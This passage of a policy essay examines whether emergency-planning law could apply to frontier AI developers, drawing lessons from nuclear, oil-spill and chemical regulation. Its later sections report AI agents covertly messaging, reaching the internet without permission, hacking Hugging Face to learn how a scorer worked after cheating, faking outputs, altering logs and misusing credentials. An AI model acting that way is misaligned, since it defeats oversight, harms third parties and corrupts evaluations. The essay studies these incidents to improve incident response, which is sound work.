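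A developer is also harder to replace. If a flood overwhelms one fire service, neighbouring services can send crews, and the Regulations allow one responder to perform another's planning duties. No other company can take over an AI developer's monitoring systems or retrain its model. The company that owns the data centre could cut off the servers, but this might also stop thousands of harmless tasks and destroy evidence. The developer therefore can't pass on the duty to be ready, even if it pays another company to do some of the work. If someone steals the model's weights, however, the developer can't stop the stolen copy either.

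The Act's planning duty depends on a responder already having public functions. A Category 1 body must plan so that it can perform "its functions" in an emergency, and other laws give fire services and councils those functions. A company largely chooses what it does. If Parliament simply added OpenAI to Category 1, the company would have to plan to perform functions that no law had assigned to it. A statute for developers would first have to give them specific tasks, such as halting a model, preserving logs and warning victims.

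Duties tied to a local area are similarly hard to apply to developers. A Category 1 responder need only assess emergencies that might affect the area where it works, but a model released in California can cause harm in Leeds and Lagos at the same time. In 2004 Baroness Buscombe told the Lords that mobile phone networks planned nationally and found it unhelpful to deal with the scheme one local area at a time. England alone has 38 local forums. Asking a developer to attend all of them would waste much of its time, and few members would know what to ask it.

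A company that expects others to bear much of the damage has too little reason to prepare. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that companies also gain from staying vague about what they would do in an incident, because precise commitments limit how they can deal with regulators and rivals. Mengesha finds that developers' published safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain much less about co-ordinating a response when prevention fails.

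Public bodies also have incentive problems. Respondents to the 2021 consultation named funding as a barrier to preparation, since the local forums rely heavily on their members' budgets. A council that must choose between an emergency exercise and road repairs may well choose the repairs. But councils don't compete with each other to release products, and voters can remove a council's leaders if a flood catches it unprepared.

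A duty to share information is hard to reconcile with commercial secrecy, especially for AI companies. Under the 2005 Regulations, a Category 1 responder can leave a risk assessment out of the register it shares with its partners if the assessment contains commercially sensitive information and sharing it would harm confidentiality. The exception is reasonable for a council that knows where a chemical company stores its stock. But almost everything worth knowing about an AI company's model is commercially sensitive, so the same exception could leave the company with almost nothing it had to share. A rule for developers would have to require disclosure to a few officials and control how they use the information. Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from disclosing, and confidentiality alone won't remove that fear.

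Most frontier developers are also based abroad, whereas a water company can't move its reservoirs. A minister or another responder can bring proceedings under the Act in the High Court, but a judgment would be harder to enforce against a company whose models, engineers and computers are in another country. Britain would have most influence over a company's British offices and sales, and could lose some of that influence if the company left.

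The small number of frontier developers makes regulation easier. The Act needs general categories because it covers hundreds of bodies, from county councils to any airport with at least 50,000 passengers a year. Even if every company that signed the Seoul commitments counted as a frontier developer, there would be only 20 or so. Officials could discuss each company's plan with the people who wrote it and set requirements that fit how the company works. But with so few companies, losing access to even one would be harmful, which gives each developer more bargaining power in these discussions.

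### Which duties would carry over

The table shows conclusions for four of the main duties. Keeping essential services running and warning the public raise separate problems for an AI company.

| Duty | Verdict | The developer's part | The state's part | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Needs changing | What its models can do and how its controls could fail | Who would be hurt, and which attackers are active | The split is the author's own; Ortega proposes a version of the developer's part |
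| Emergency planning | Carries over for the model; the wider response belongs with the state | Detect, stop, preserve evidence, notify | Protect the public and essential services, investigate crimes | Author's own |
| Exercises | Carries over, with joint exercises added | Test its own shutdown and call-out procedures | Run exercises across companies and agencies | Mengesha includes drills; the split is the author's own |
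| Co-operation | Needs changing | Share plans and warnings nationally | Convene the companies and keep their secrets | Mengesha |

**Risk assessment.** Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can find flaws in the software that runs water pumps. The developer knows better than anyone how reliably the model does this and whether the model's safeguards would prevent it, but probably doesn't know which British water companies use that software or whether a hostile state has been probing them. If the developer and public emergency responders each assess only what they can see, neither will notice how serious the risk is.

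The British rules offer a partial solution. Ministers can issue a risk assessment that Category 1 responders must adopt, and local responders pool their own assessments in a shared register. A similar system for AI would need developers to report what their models can do and officials to tell developers which risks to worry about. Ortega's national security case would supply much of the information needed from developers, at least for models they plan to release.

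The emergency planning requirements about who decides, whom they consult and whom they tell could apply to a developer almost unchanged. They would rule out the vague one-sentence plan that might satisfy California law. Officials' lack of technical knowledge would mostly not matter, because a civil servant can check that a plan names a duty manager without understanding the model.

The developer's plan should cover its model and its own systems. It shouldn't extend to moving hospital patients, restoring a power grid or arresting thieves, because the developer has neither the authority nor the skills for these tasks, and few people would want it to acquire them. But the plan needs to include telling public responders what they are dealing with. Staff at a hospital that has lost its records will respond differently if they know that the AI agent that caused the loss has stopped.

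A developer can test alone whether its night shift knows how to stop an agent, but it needs joint exercises to find out whether the government's duty officer understands the call, or whether the owner of a data centre would act on its request. Joint exercises are a modest demand, since Lord Bassam expected private utilities to join one or two a year. The Regulations don't fix how often a Category 1 responder must hold an exercise. A rule for AI companies might need to, because a developer can replace its models and tools several times in a year, and last year's exercise may have tested a system that no longer exists.

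Mengesha proposes a national Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of possible crises. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans for these crises, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

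One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is. The developer might plan to ask a cloud company to shut off the servers within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, but the two conflict. The authority could find this conflict before an incident and get the companies to resolve it.

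Some experiments suggest that people co-operate less under this sort of uncertainty. Mengesha cites games about preventing climate disaster in which players contribute too little when they don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to co-operate. AI companies may also hold back if they can't tell what the others would do.

The registry shares a weakness with the American safety frameworks. Mengesha suggests that companies could post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met, but this would encourage them to choose triggers that are unlikely to be met. To counter this, the proposal would reward better plans, for instance with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and have an independent panel set the scenarios and auditing rules, although someone would still have to judge which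 plans were better.

Mengesha thinks transparency may achieve a lot even without legal commitments. The record of Category 2 responders gives reason for doubt, because these companies participate unevenly despite their legal duty to co-operate. But a utility may have to deal with many local forums, most of which discuss matters that don't concern it. A single national body that dealt only with AI might get better attendance. If it didn't, officials would at least know which of the few companies to call.

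### What kind of body a developer resembles

A frontier developer doesn't belong in Category 1. The test in the 2022 review requires a Category 1 body to be one of the main organisations in most local emergencies, and AI companies have no role in the great majority of floods, fires and train crashes. The review also warned that adding too many bodies with little to contribute would make the system less efficient.

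Category 2 fits better when a developer is helping with an incident that began outside the company. If police are investigating a kidnapping and the suspect has been using a chatbot, the company may have useful records. If a hospital relies on an AI service that fails during a flood, the company can help restore it. Ministers could amend the list to add developers and, according to the explanatory notes, can add a body for specified functions only. This would be a fairly easy improvement, but it would do little about incidents that begin inside the company.

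For those incidents, a developer most resembles the operator of a hazardous plant, because its activity creates the danger and its staff understand the process and can shut it down. British law already treats such operators separately. Under the Regulations, Category 1 responders need not carry out their general planning duties for major accidents at certain hazardous industrial sites, accidents involving dangerous fluids in pipelines, or radiation emergencies, because other regulations cover them. Ortega and Mengesha have both drawn ideas about AI from nuclear safety, though neither compared it with the categories in the British Act.

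Frontier AI developers only partly resemble chemical plant operators. A chemical plant occupies a fixed site and its neighbours know it is there, whereas a model can be copied onto a hard drive and an agent can affect a company that has never heard of the developer. Developers might therefore need duties to prepare for their own incidents, like those of a plant operator, and separate duties to co-operate in other people's emergencies, like those of Category 2 responders.

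Treating a developer like a plant operator would also require a public body to plan for what happens outside the company. Local councils do this for the most hazardous industrial sites, but no council could do it for a model whose victims might be anywhere in the country. Central government would have to do it, and it has no general legal duty to keep such a plan.

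## Whether plans required by law have worked in other industries

American nuclear law requires emergency plans for both a nuclear plant and the area around it. The operator plans for the site, and state and local governments plan for the people nearby. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans*, a new reactor can't get a full operating licence until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds "reasonable assurance" that adequate measures can and will protect the public in an emergency. The NRC assesses the operator's plan and relies on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the state and local plans.

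Few private companies have stricter planning duties than nuclear power companies, so their industry is a good place to look for evidence that such duties improve the response to an incident. The law also required oil companies to have plans, and one of those plans failed badly.

### Fifteen minutes to declare an emergency

The NRC wrote these rules after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It proposed them that December, discussed them with state and local officials, utilities and the public at four workshops in January 1980, and adopted them that August. The rules set 16 standards for emergency plans, on matters such as staffing, exercises, warning the public and treating contaminated casualties.

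A nuclear plant's operator has to decide in advance which instrument readings amount to an emergency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* calls these emergency action levels. One might be a certain pressure inside the containment building. The operator agrees on the initial levels with state and local governments, and the NRC approves them.

If the pressure passes the agreed level, operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency, and they may not use that time to try to fix the plant and avoid declaring one. They then have 15 minutes to notify the state and local authorities, who must be able to warn people within about ten miles in roughly another 15 minutes. The sirens could sound about 45 minutes after the reading. The American AI laws allow developers 24 hours to report an incident, even when lives are in imminent danger.

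Fixed levels also reduce a manager's temptation to delay an embarrassing announcement, because a pressure reading is hard to dispute. In an emergency, an automatic link sends readings from the plant's computers to the NRC, so officials don't depend entirely on what the operator tells them.

Each site holds an exercise with the outside authorities every two years, and smaller drills in between. The exercises in each eight-year cycle must include an armed attack, an accident that escalates quickly and an event that releases little or no radiation. They vary partly so that staff can't guess what comes next. The operator must hold another exercise if the NRC, after consulting FEMA, can't conclude that the plan would protect the public or that staff have kept their skills. The operator must also correct any weakness that a drill reveals.

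It is harder to say how well these plans would work in a real accident. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, says there has been no "general emergency", the most serious of the four official classes, since these criteria were introduced. That is a good record for reactor safety, but it also means that no American plant has had to use its full plan for the kind of accident that most worries people. The exercises show that staff can make the right decisions on time, but not that thousands of frightened people would leave as quickly as the official evacuation estimates assume.

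The rules also let an operator get a licence when a local government refuses to take part in planning, if the operator shows that its own plan makes up for the gap. The NRC may then presume that local officials would generally follow the operator's plan in a real emergency, unless someone produces evidence that they wouldn't. This is a rather hopeful assumption, because officials who objected to a plan and never rehearsed it might not follow it very well.

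The NRC (2026) proposed in July to let every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, which is already available for some newer designs. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, operators would get more flexibility over public alert systems, changes to their plans and the exercises they hold before starting up. The NRC hopes to have a final rule ready for its commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

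Opponents of detailed AI rules could cite this as evidence that such rules eventually stop being useful, but the NRC has had more than 40 years of exercises to learn from about which details matter, and no AI regulator has had any. Flexible rules also need experienced examiners. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the agency has been losing staff unusually fast, and that a commissioner told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry's security, says in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* that the NRC has eliminated its office for nuclear security and incident response.

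### An approved plan that collected 3% of the oil

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, and oil flowed from BP's Macondo well until the company capped it on 15 July. BP had a 582-page regional plan for oil spills. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reported that the plan named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, and that its list of sensitive local species included walruses, sea otters and seals, none of which live near the Gulf.

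Other oil companies' plans had similar errors. Five large companies had bought their plans from the same small Texas subcontractor, according to a Washington Post article that the Society of Environmental Journalists quoted. Three of the five plans listed the dead expert, and four mentioned walruses.

The mention of walruses suggests that nobody had read the plans carefully, but the U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011), by a team of federal and state officials, describes more serious faults. It found that BP's plan met the federal standards and that the government had approved it. The plan assumed a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day from the most threatening of BP's wells in the region, and a separate document for the Macondo well assumed 162,000. The well released about 60,000 a day at first. BP's contractors had skimmers, which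 collect floating oil, with an official capacity of almost 492,000 barrels a day. That was about eight times the well's initial flow, but they recovered only 3 or 4% of the oil.

The official formula caused much of the error. It counted 20% of the maximum rate at which a skimmer could pump liquid as its capacity. But a skimmer has to reach the oil before it can pump it, and the oil had spread across the open sea. Responders also had to keep a five-mile safety zone around the crowded well site, which made skimming less productive. BP had met a standard based on pumping rate rather than on how much oil its skimmers could recover at sea, and that standard gave oil companies little reason to buy better skimmers.

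A law on AI incidents could easily repeat this mistake if inspectors timed only how fast a developer stopped an agent after an alarm. A company might pass every inspection and still fail to stop an agent in a real incident because no alarm went off.

BP's plan also dealt mostly with oil that had already escaped. Federal regulations didn't require the plan to cover capping a well, drilling a relief well or containing oil underwater. Rick Steiner, a marine conservationist on the board of the campaign group PEER, complained that the plan didn't discuss how to stop a deep-water blowout. Engineers had to design and build the necessary equipment while the oil was flowing. The equipment they fitted to the well captured about 17% of the oil, far more than the skimmers did.

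The official inquiry, a commission that President Obama set up, reached a similar view. According to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), two of the commission's reports found that industry and government were completely unprepared for a major blowout, and that neither had invested enough in ways to contain a spill. The article adds that the response was impressive once it began.

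Many of those who had to work with BP had never seen its plan. The Coast Guard, which would direct the response at sea, had the right to comment on the plan but hadn't done so. Its local planning committee for the New Orleans area was supposed to meet every year but met seven times in ten years, apparently without anyone from local government. The committee's plan included a blowout of 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day, while BP's assumed up to 250,000. A single joint exercise would probably have revealed the difference.

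Compulsory planning has had some success. According to the U.S. Coast Guard review, the system Congress created after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year. The Coast Guard has an interest in reporting success, though the review criticizes the service in other respects. The review also describes how success weakened the system. As large spills became rarer, fewer officers had ever handled one, and interest in preparing for them faded. AI developers could have the same problem after a few years without a serious incident.

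The sociologist Lee Clarke had described plans like BP's in *Mission Improbable* (1999), calling them "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for disasters they have little or no experience of, and the plans' main effect is to persuade regulators and the public that someone has the danger under control. His examples included plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills and for surviving a nuclear war. The people who write such plans may be sincere. They may know how to clean up a small spill and assume that the same methods, with more boats, will work on a huge one.

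### What the studies measured

The European Union's Seveso rules for chemical sites, named after an Italian town that suffered a dioxin leak in 1976, divide emergency planning between operators and authorities much as American nuclear law does. At the most dangerous sites, the operator writes an internal emergency plan and gives the authorities the information they need to write an external one. This division is sensible, but it doesn't show that the plans succeed.

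Some evidence on results comes from the United States, which tightened its own rules after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. Since 1992 companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to analyse what could go wrong, write procedures for normal work and emergencies, and audit themselves every three years. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that safety practices improved. They also cite a 40% fall in the industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997, but this is weak evidence for the rules because half of that period came before the first of them existed.

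Good studies of rules that make companies plan are scarce. Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted in *Management-Based Strategies* that researchers had done relatively few empirical ones. One of the strongest is *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007). In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear followed just over 31,000 plants and compared those that had to plan with those that didn't. The plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases by more, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

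This is better evidence than the fall in damage claims because it has a comparison group. But states that passed such laws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the result. Coglianese and Lazer mention that many New England states cut their toxic emissions faster than average without comparable programmes.

A bigger difficulty is that pollution differs from an emergency. A factory uses chemicals every day, so its managers soon find out whether a change has worked, and using less may save them money. Massachusetts required factories to plan but not to carry out their plans, and about 80% of those that answered a survey had carried out at least some of the projects they had planned. An AI company has less to gain from carrying out an incident plan.

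According to Coglianese and Lazer, the state need only require a plan if planning reveals changes that benefit the company. If the changes cost the company more than it gains, the state must also check that the company carries them out. They think the second case is probably the most common. Incident planning for AI seems to be an example of it.

However, compelling companies to act on their plans can discourage them from looking for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. It also sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a $2 million safety measure that would benefit only the public but that the regulator would make it buy. On average, the first possibility is worth $100,000 and the second costs $200,000, so the company would rather not plan at all. For the same reason, an AI developer might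 avoid studying how its agents could escape. The state would therefore have to check both how thoroughly a company looked for problems and what it did about those it found.

Such checks can be difficult, as American food safety shows. From the late 1990s, meat and fish companies had to identify where food could become contaminated, set a limit for each point and monitor it. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the company hadn't finished analysing the hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant it oversaw, but they lacked the training to judge whether a plan was any good and could only check whether staff followed it.

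Even so, the department found between 10% and 60% less salmonella in meat than before, depending on the product. Even poor plans may have helped, but the department had also set limits on salmonella and begun testing for it at around the same time, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from the plans. Nobody can test an incident plan in a laboratory, so a regulator for AI would have to rely on exercises instead.

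### Written plans and practised ones

A company has a documented plan if the plan exists and contains everything on the regulator's list. It has a practised plan if its staff have carried out the plan under conditions they didn't choose and have corrected what went wrong. BP had only a documented plan. Nuclear operators have something much closer to a practised one, although no major release of radiation has tested it. The two industries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove which rules mattered, but it does suggest that an AI law should require practised plans.

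A scenario can involve a large incident and still be unrealistic if it assumes the response will go too well. BP planned for a bigger leak than the one it had, but assumed that its equipment would work far better than it did. An AI exercise could be similarly unrealistic if the agent always stopped when told to, or if the one engineer who understood the monitoring system was always at work. Nuclear operators write their own scenarios and must send them to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise. For AI exercises, an outsider should probably choose the hour, which agent is involved and something that fails during the response.

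An outside reviewer also has to see the plan in use. The Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor only once a year and examined a single product line. On about half of those visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer quote a critic's warning that companies have little reason not to falsify such records. Private auditors could do more of the checking, but they may be lenient with the companies that pay them.

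A plan must also give somebody the means and authority to stop the source of the harm, which BP's plan did not. The American chemical rules require written steps for emergency shutdown. A nuclear plant's plan must name who takes charge, and the operator must show that staff on shift have no other duties that would interfere with their emergency role. If an AI company gave its night engineer the power to stop any agent but also made that engineer responsible for keeping the service running for customers, the two duties would conflict in an emergency. No study shows how much difference clear authority to stop the source makes by itself, but it is inexpensive to provide.

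California's law on published safety frameworks asks mainly for a documented plan, since officials don't watch anyone carry it out.

### What AI lacks

Nuclear engineers know fairly well what danger they are planning for. A damaged reactor may release radiation, and certain readings warn of it. AI developers face several quite different dangers and have no agreed way to measure most of them. A few events, such as someone copying a model's weights, would be clear enough to serve as an alarm. But no instrument detects that a model has begun to deceive its developer, or that a customer's innocent-looking questions are about a weapon.

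A nuclear plant also has a fixed location, so planners can tell its neighbours every year what to do in an accident and identify the hospitals that could treat them. For AI, the authorities would have to organise their plans by the service at risk, such as hospitals or electricity. These plans would be less precise, but a hospital needs a plan for losing its computers whatever the cause.

The history of AI accidents is also short. American chemical companies must consider previous incidents when they decide which processes to examine first. AI developers have the roughly 30 accounts of misbehaving agents from 2026 and little from before then. A longer record would help them prepare only for accidents similar to those in it. The oil industry had dealt with thousands of spills and still wasn't ready for a deep-water blowout. A developer that planned only for agents filling in the wrong government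 form could be just as unready for an agent trying to avoid being shut down.

These gaps make fantasy documents a real danger for AI. If a law demanded a convincing plan for every imaginable catastrophe, companies would write convincing plans even for those they couldn't handle. It might be better to require proven procedures for incidents that have already happened, and to let a developer admit that it has no effective response to some of the worst catastrophes. Officials could then decide whether the company should be taking that risk. Such an admission about deep-water blowouts would have been more useful to the American government than BP's figure of 492,000 barrels.

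Officials could approve plans in advance more easily for frontier AI than for older industries, because few companies develop it. The American rules on chemical accidents cover more than 25,000 sites, far too many for officials to approve every plan beforehand. Coglianese and Lazer explain that advance approval is most useful when a good plan is hard to define, and most practical when there are few plans to read. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, although officials would still need enough expertise to recognize a bad plan.

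The other advantage is that developers can rehearse realistically. Nuclear operators have to practise on simulators because they can't damage a real reactor, but an AI company can run the actual model in a sealed copy of its own systems, hide a fault in the controls and see how long its staff take to notice. It can do this every week. The model may behave differently if it can tell that the incident is an exercise, but the staff will still make real mistakes.

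## Whether developers prepare well without being made to

Developers can rehearse their response to a model's escape without being legally required to, so some may have been well prepared before the incidents of 2026. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, set out what eight developers had published or told it about incident response. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are Chinese and must report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities, but that duty mainly concerns what a chatbot writes.

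Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with the authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both depend on how dangerous a model is, so neither clearly applied to an agent that broke out of a test. The institute found no commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI to notify governments.

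Z.ai and OpenAI described their plans in more detail when the institute surveyed them. Z.ai reported a documented plan with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, a procedure for contacting government agencies and at least one full live drill in the past year. It could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI reported formal plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalation, response leads and staff on call. It had recently rolled back an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering.

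A council's emergency planner would recognise most of these arrangements, but survey answers can't show whether staff will follow the plan outside normal working hours.

Incident response gets less attention in the safety policies that developers publish. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements, which do not include incident response. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, eleven cover the security of model weights, and eight give conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the evidence for its risk assessments, which is sensible but can help only with future incidents.

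### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI needed its plan in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble to the spring, when agents in training faced tasks they couldn't complete with the tools they had. In May they began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, which became a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the same store to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access around that time, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand the importance of the message board.

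On 27 June a monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and saw that the agents were using the store to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded and crashed the store. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents were back on the internet.

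| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online, run code on 41 of its servers and copy private code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that unknown AI agents have attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI at 12:03 UTC; responders start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
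| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the attack. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction, according to which the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face therefore disclosed the attack publicly about three days after the last action.

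When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Few incident plans would have anticipated this problem. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, and it advises other companies to have one ready.

Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker. The agents did much of their damage on a Saturday and a Sunday. OpenAI's three alarms, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also came at weekends. A company that holds its drills only on weekdays may not be testing the people who would have to respond at a weekend.

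On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to stop the tests after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from its systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders presumably needed some of those hours to work out which test was responsible. Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version to shut down.

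In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the statement didn't mention the missed warnings of May and June, which some of its staff already knew about. The company published them in August.

### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Platformer points out that the company didn't have to invite them or publish so much detail. Three researchers spent six days on the work and took no payment from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the week they studied and that 700 had joined the attack.

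Their most useful correction concerned the agents' motive. OpenAI had first said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they feared it would detect that they had cheated. A company that believed the first explanation might have tried to keep the answers off the internet, which would have done little good.

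The reviewers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation or its planned repairs, so they couldn't judge whether it had responded well. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, but most of what the public knows about OpenAI's response comes from the company itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether clearer instructions might have helped.

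### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes to its incident plan within about five weeks of discovering its role in the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings contributed. The company is writing clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

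Probably the most important change is that responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the new rule had applied to that alert, they would have needed to establish that the alarm was false to keep the test running.

OpenAI also now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because staff had improved the monitors'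 ability to detect this behaviour after studying the breach.

### Would the law have required a report?

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception category could have applied. The agents faked the output of some commands and tried to alter logs, but Greenblatt writes that deceiving humans rarely seemed to be their goal. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

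The New York and Illinois laws probably wouldn't cover the breach in 2027 either, since they use the same list. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered it.

It is less clear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the incident, though OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. If a court decided that this was enough to bring the incident under the Act, the Code of Practice would probably have given OpenAI five days to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the Code and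 the Commission's guidelines as the most authoritative reading of the Act available, although neither is binding.

A second case was harder to classify because it did little damage. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers revealed this in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* found that the Code's deadlines for security breaches and serious harm don't obviously fit such an event. The Commission confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it.

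| Regime | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report required, according to state officials | Not covered, according to Mission Local |
| New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Probably no report required | Probably no report required |
| European Union | Unclear; OpenAI notified the authorities | Unclear; OpenAI filed a report |
| Federal practices (October 2026) | Would ask for a report, but voluntary | Would ask for a report, but voluntary |

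Both events fit the federal definition of a control incident, but that definition didn't exist until October.

A report on 20 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. If the law had required developers to report any unauthorised internet access, OpenAI's duty to report could have begun on 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. Somebody at the company would have had to decide whether the internal team's observation had to be reported, and might have warned the leaders who didn't understand it in July. An official who read the report might not have predicted an attack, but could have asked why agents were still able to reach the internet.

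GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends a similar duty in its September 2026 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The proposal would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use, require independent investigations of serious cases, and specify which data developers must preserve. The EU regime does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

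Two of GovAI's other recommendations would have been useful in July. One is a more reliable way to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and didn't learn who was responsible until four days later. The other is that developers should have to plan their repairs and someone should check that they carry them out. After the crash on 4 July, an outside check might have found that the rebuilt store still gave agents a way onto the internet, which OpenAI's own engineers had missed.

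### How many incidents there have been

Published counts differ because they include different kinds of cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's figure of 44, compared with the roughly 30 accounts mentioned earlier. METR's count includes cases where agents faked results or acted against a user's intentions. Some of the 44 came from METR's own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that there may be much more severe cases that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

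California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives the best indication of how many incidents have not been made public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had published 27 incidents by 16 November but had told investigators of more than 80. If the allegation is correct, the public had heard about no more than a third of them, though many may have been minor and they were not necessarily all successful attacks.

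OpenAI has also been slow to disclose some cases. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the six it released on 16 September included several from 25 May, nearly four months earlier. In one, a model answering a routine question used somebody's exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it couldn't find. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company added four more cases in October. It rated two of them "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

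The German wiki incident shows more clearly that OpenAI sometimes chose to say nothing. The company had known about it for weeks before Reuters reported it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out an incident because it resembles earlier ones does little to help the people who run the wiki, though it might be a reasonable policy for a scientific journal.

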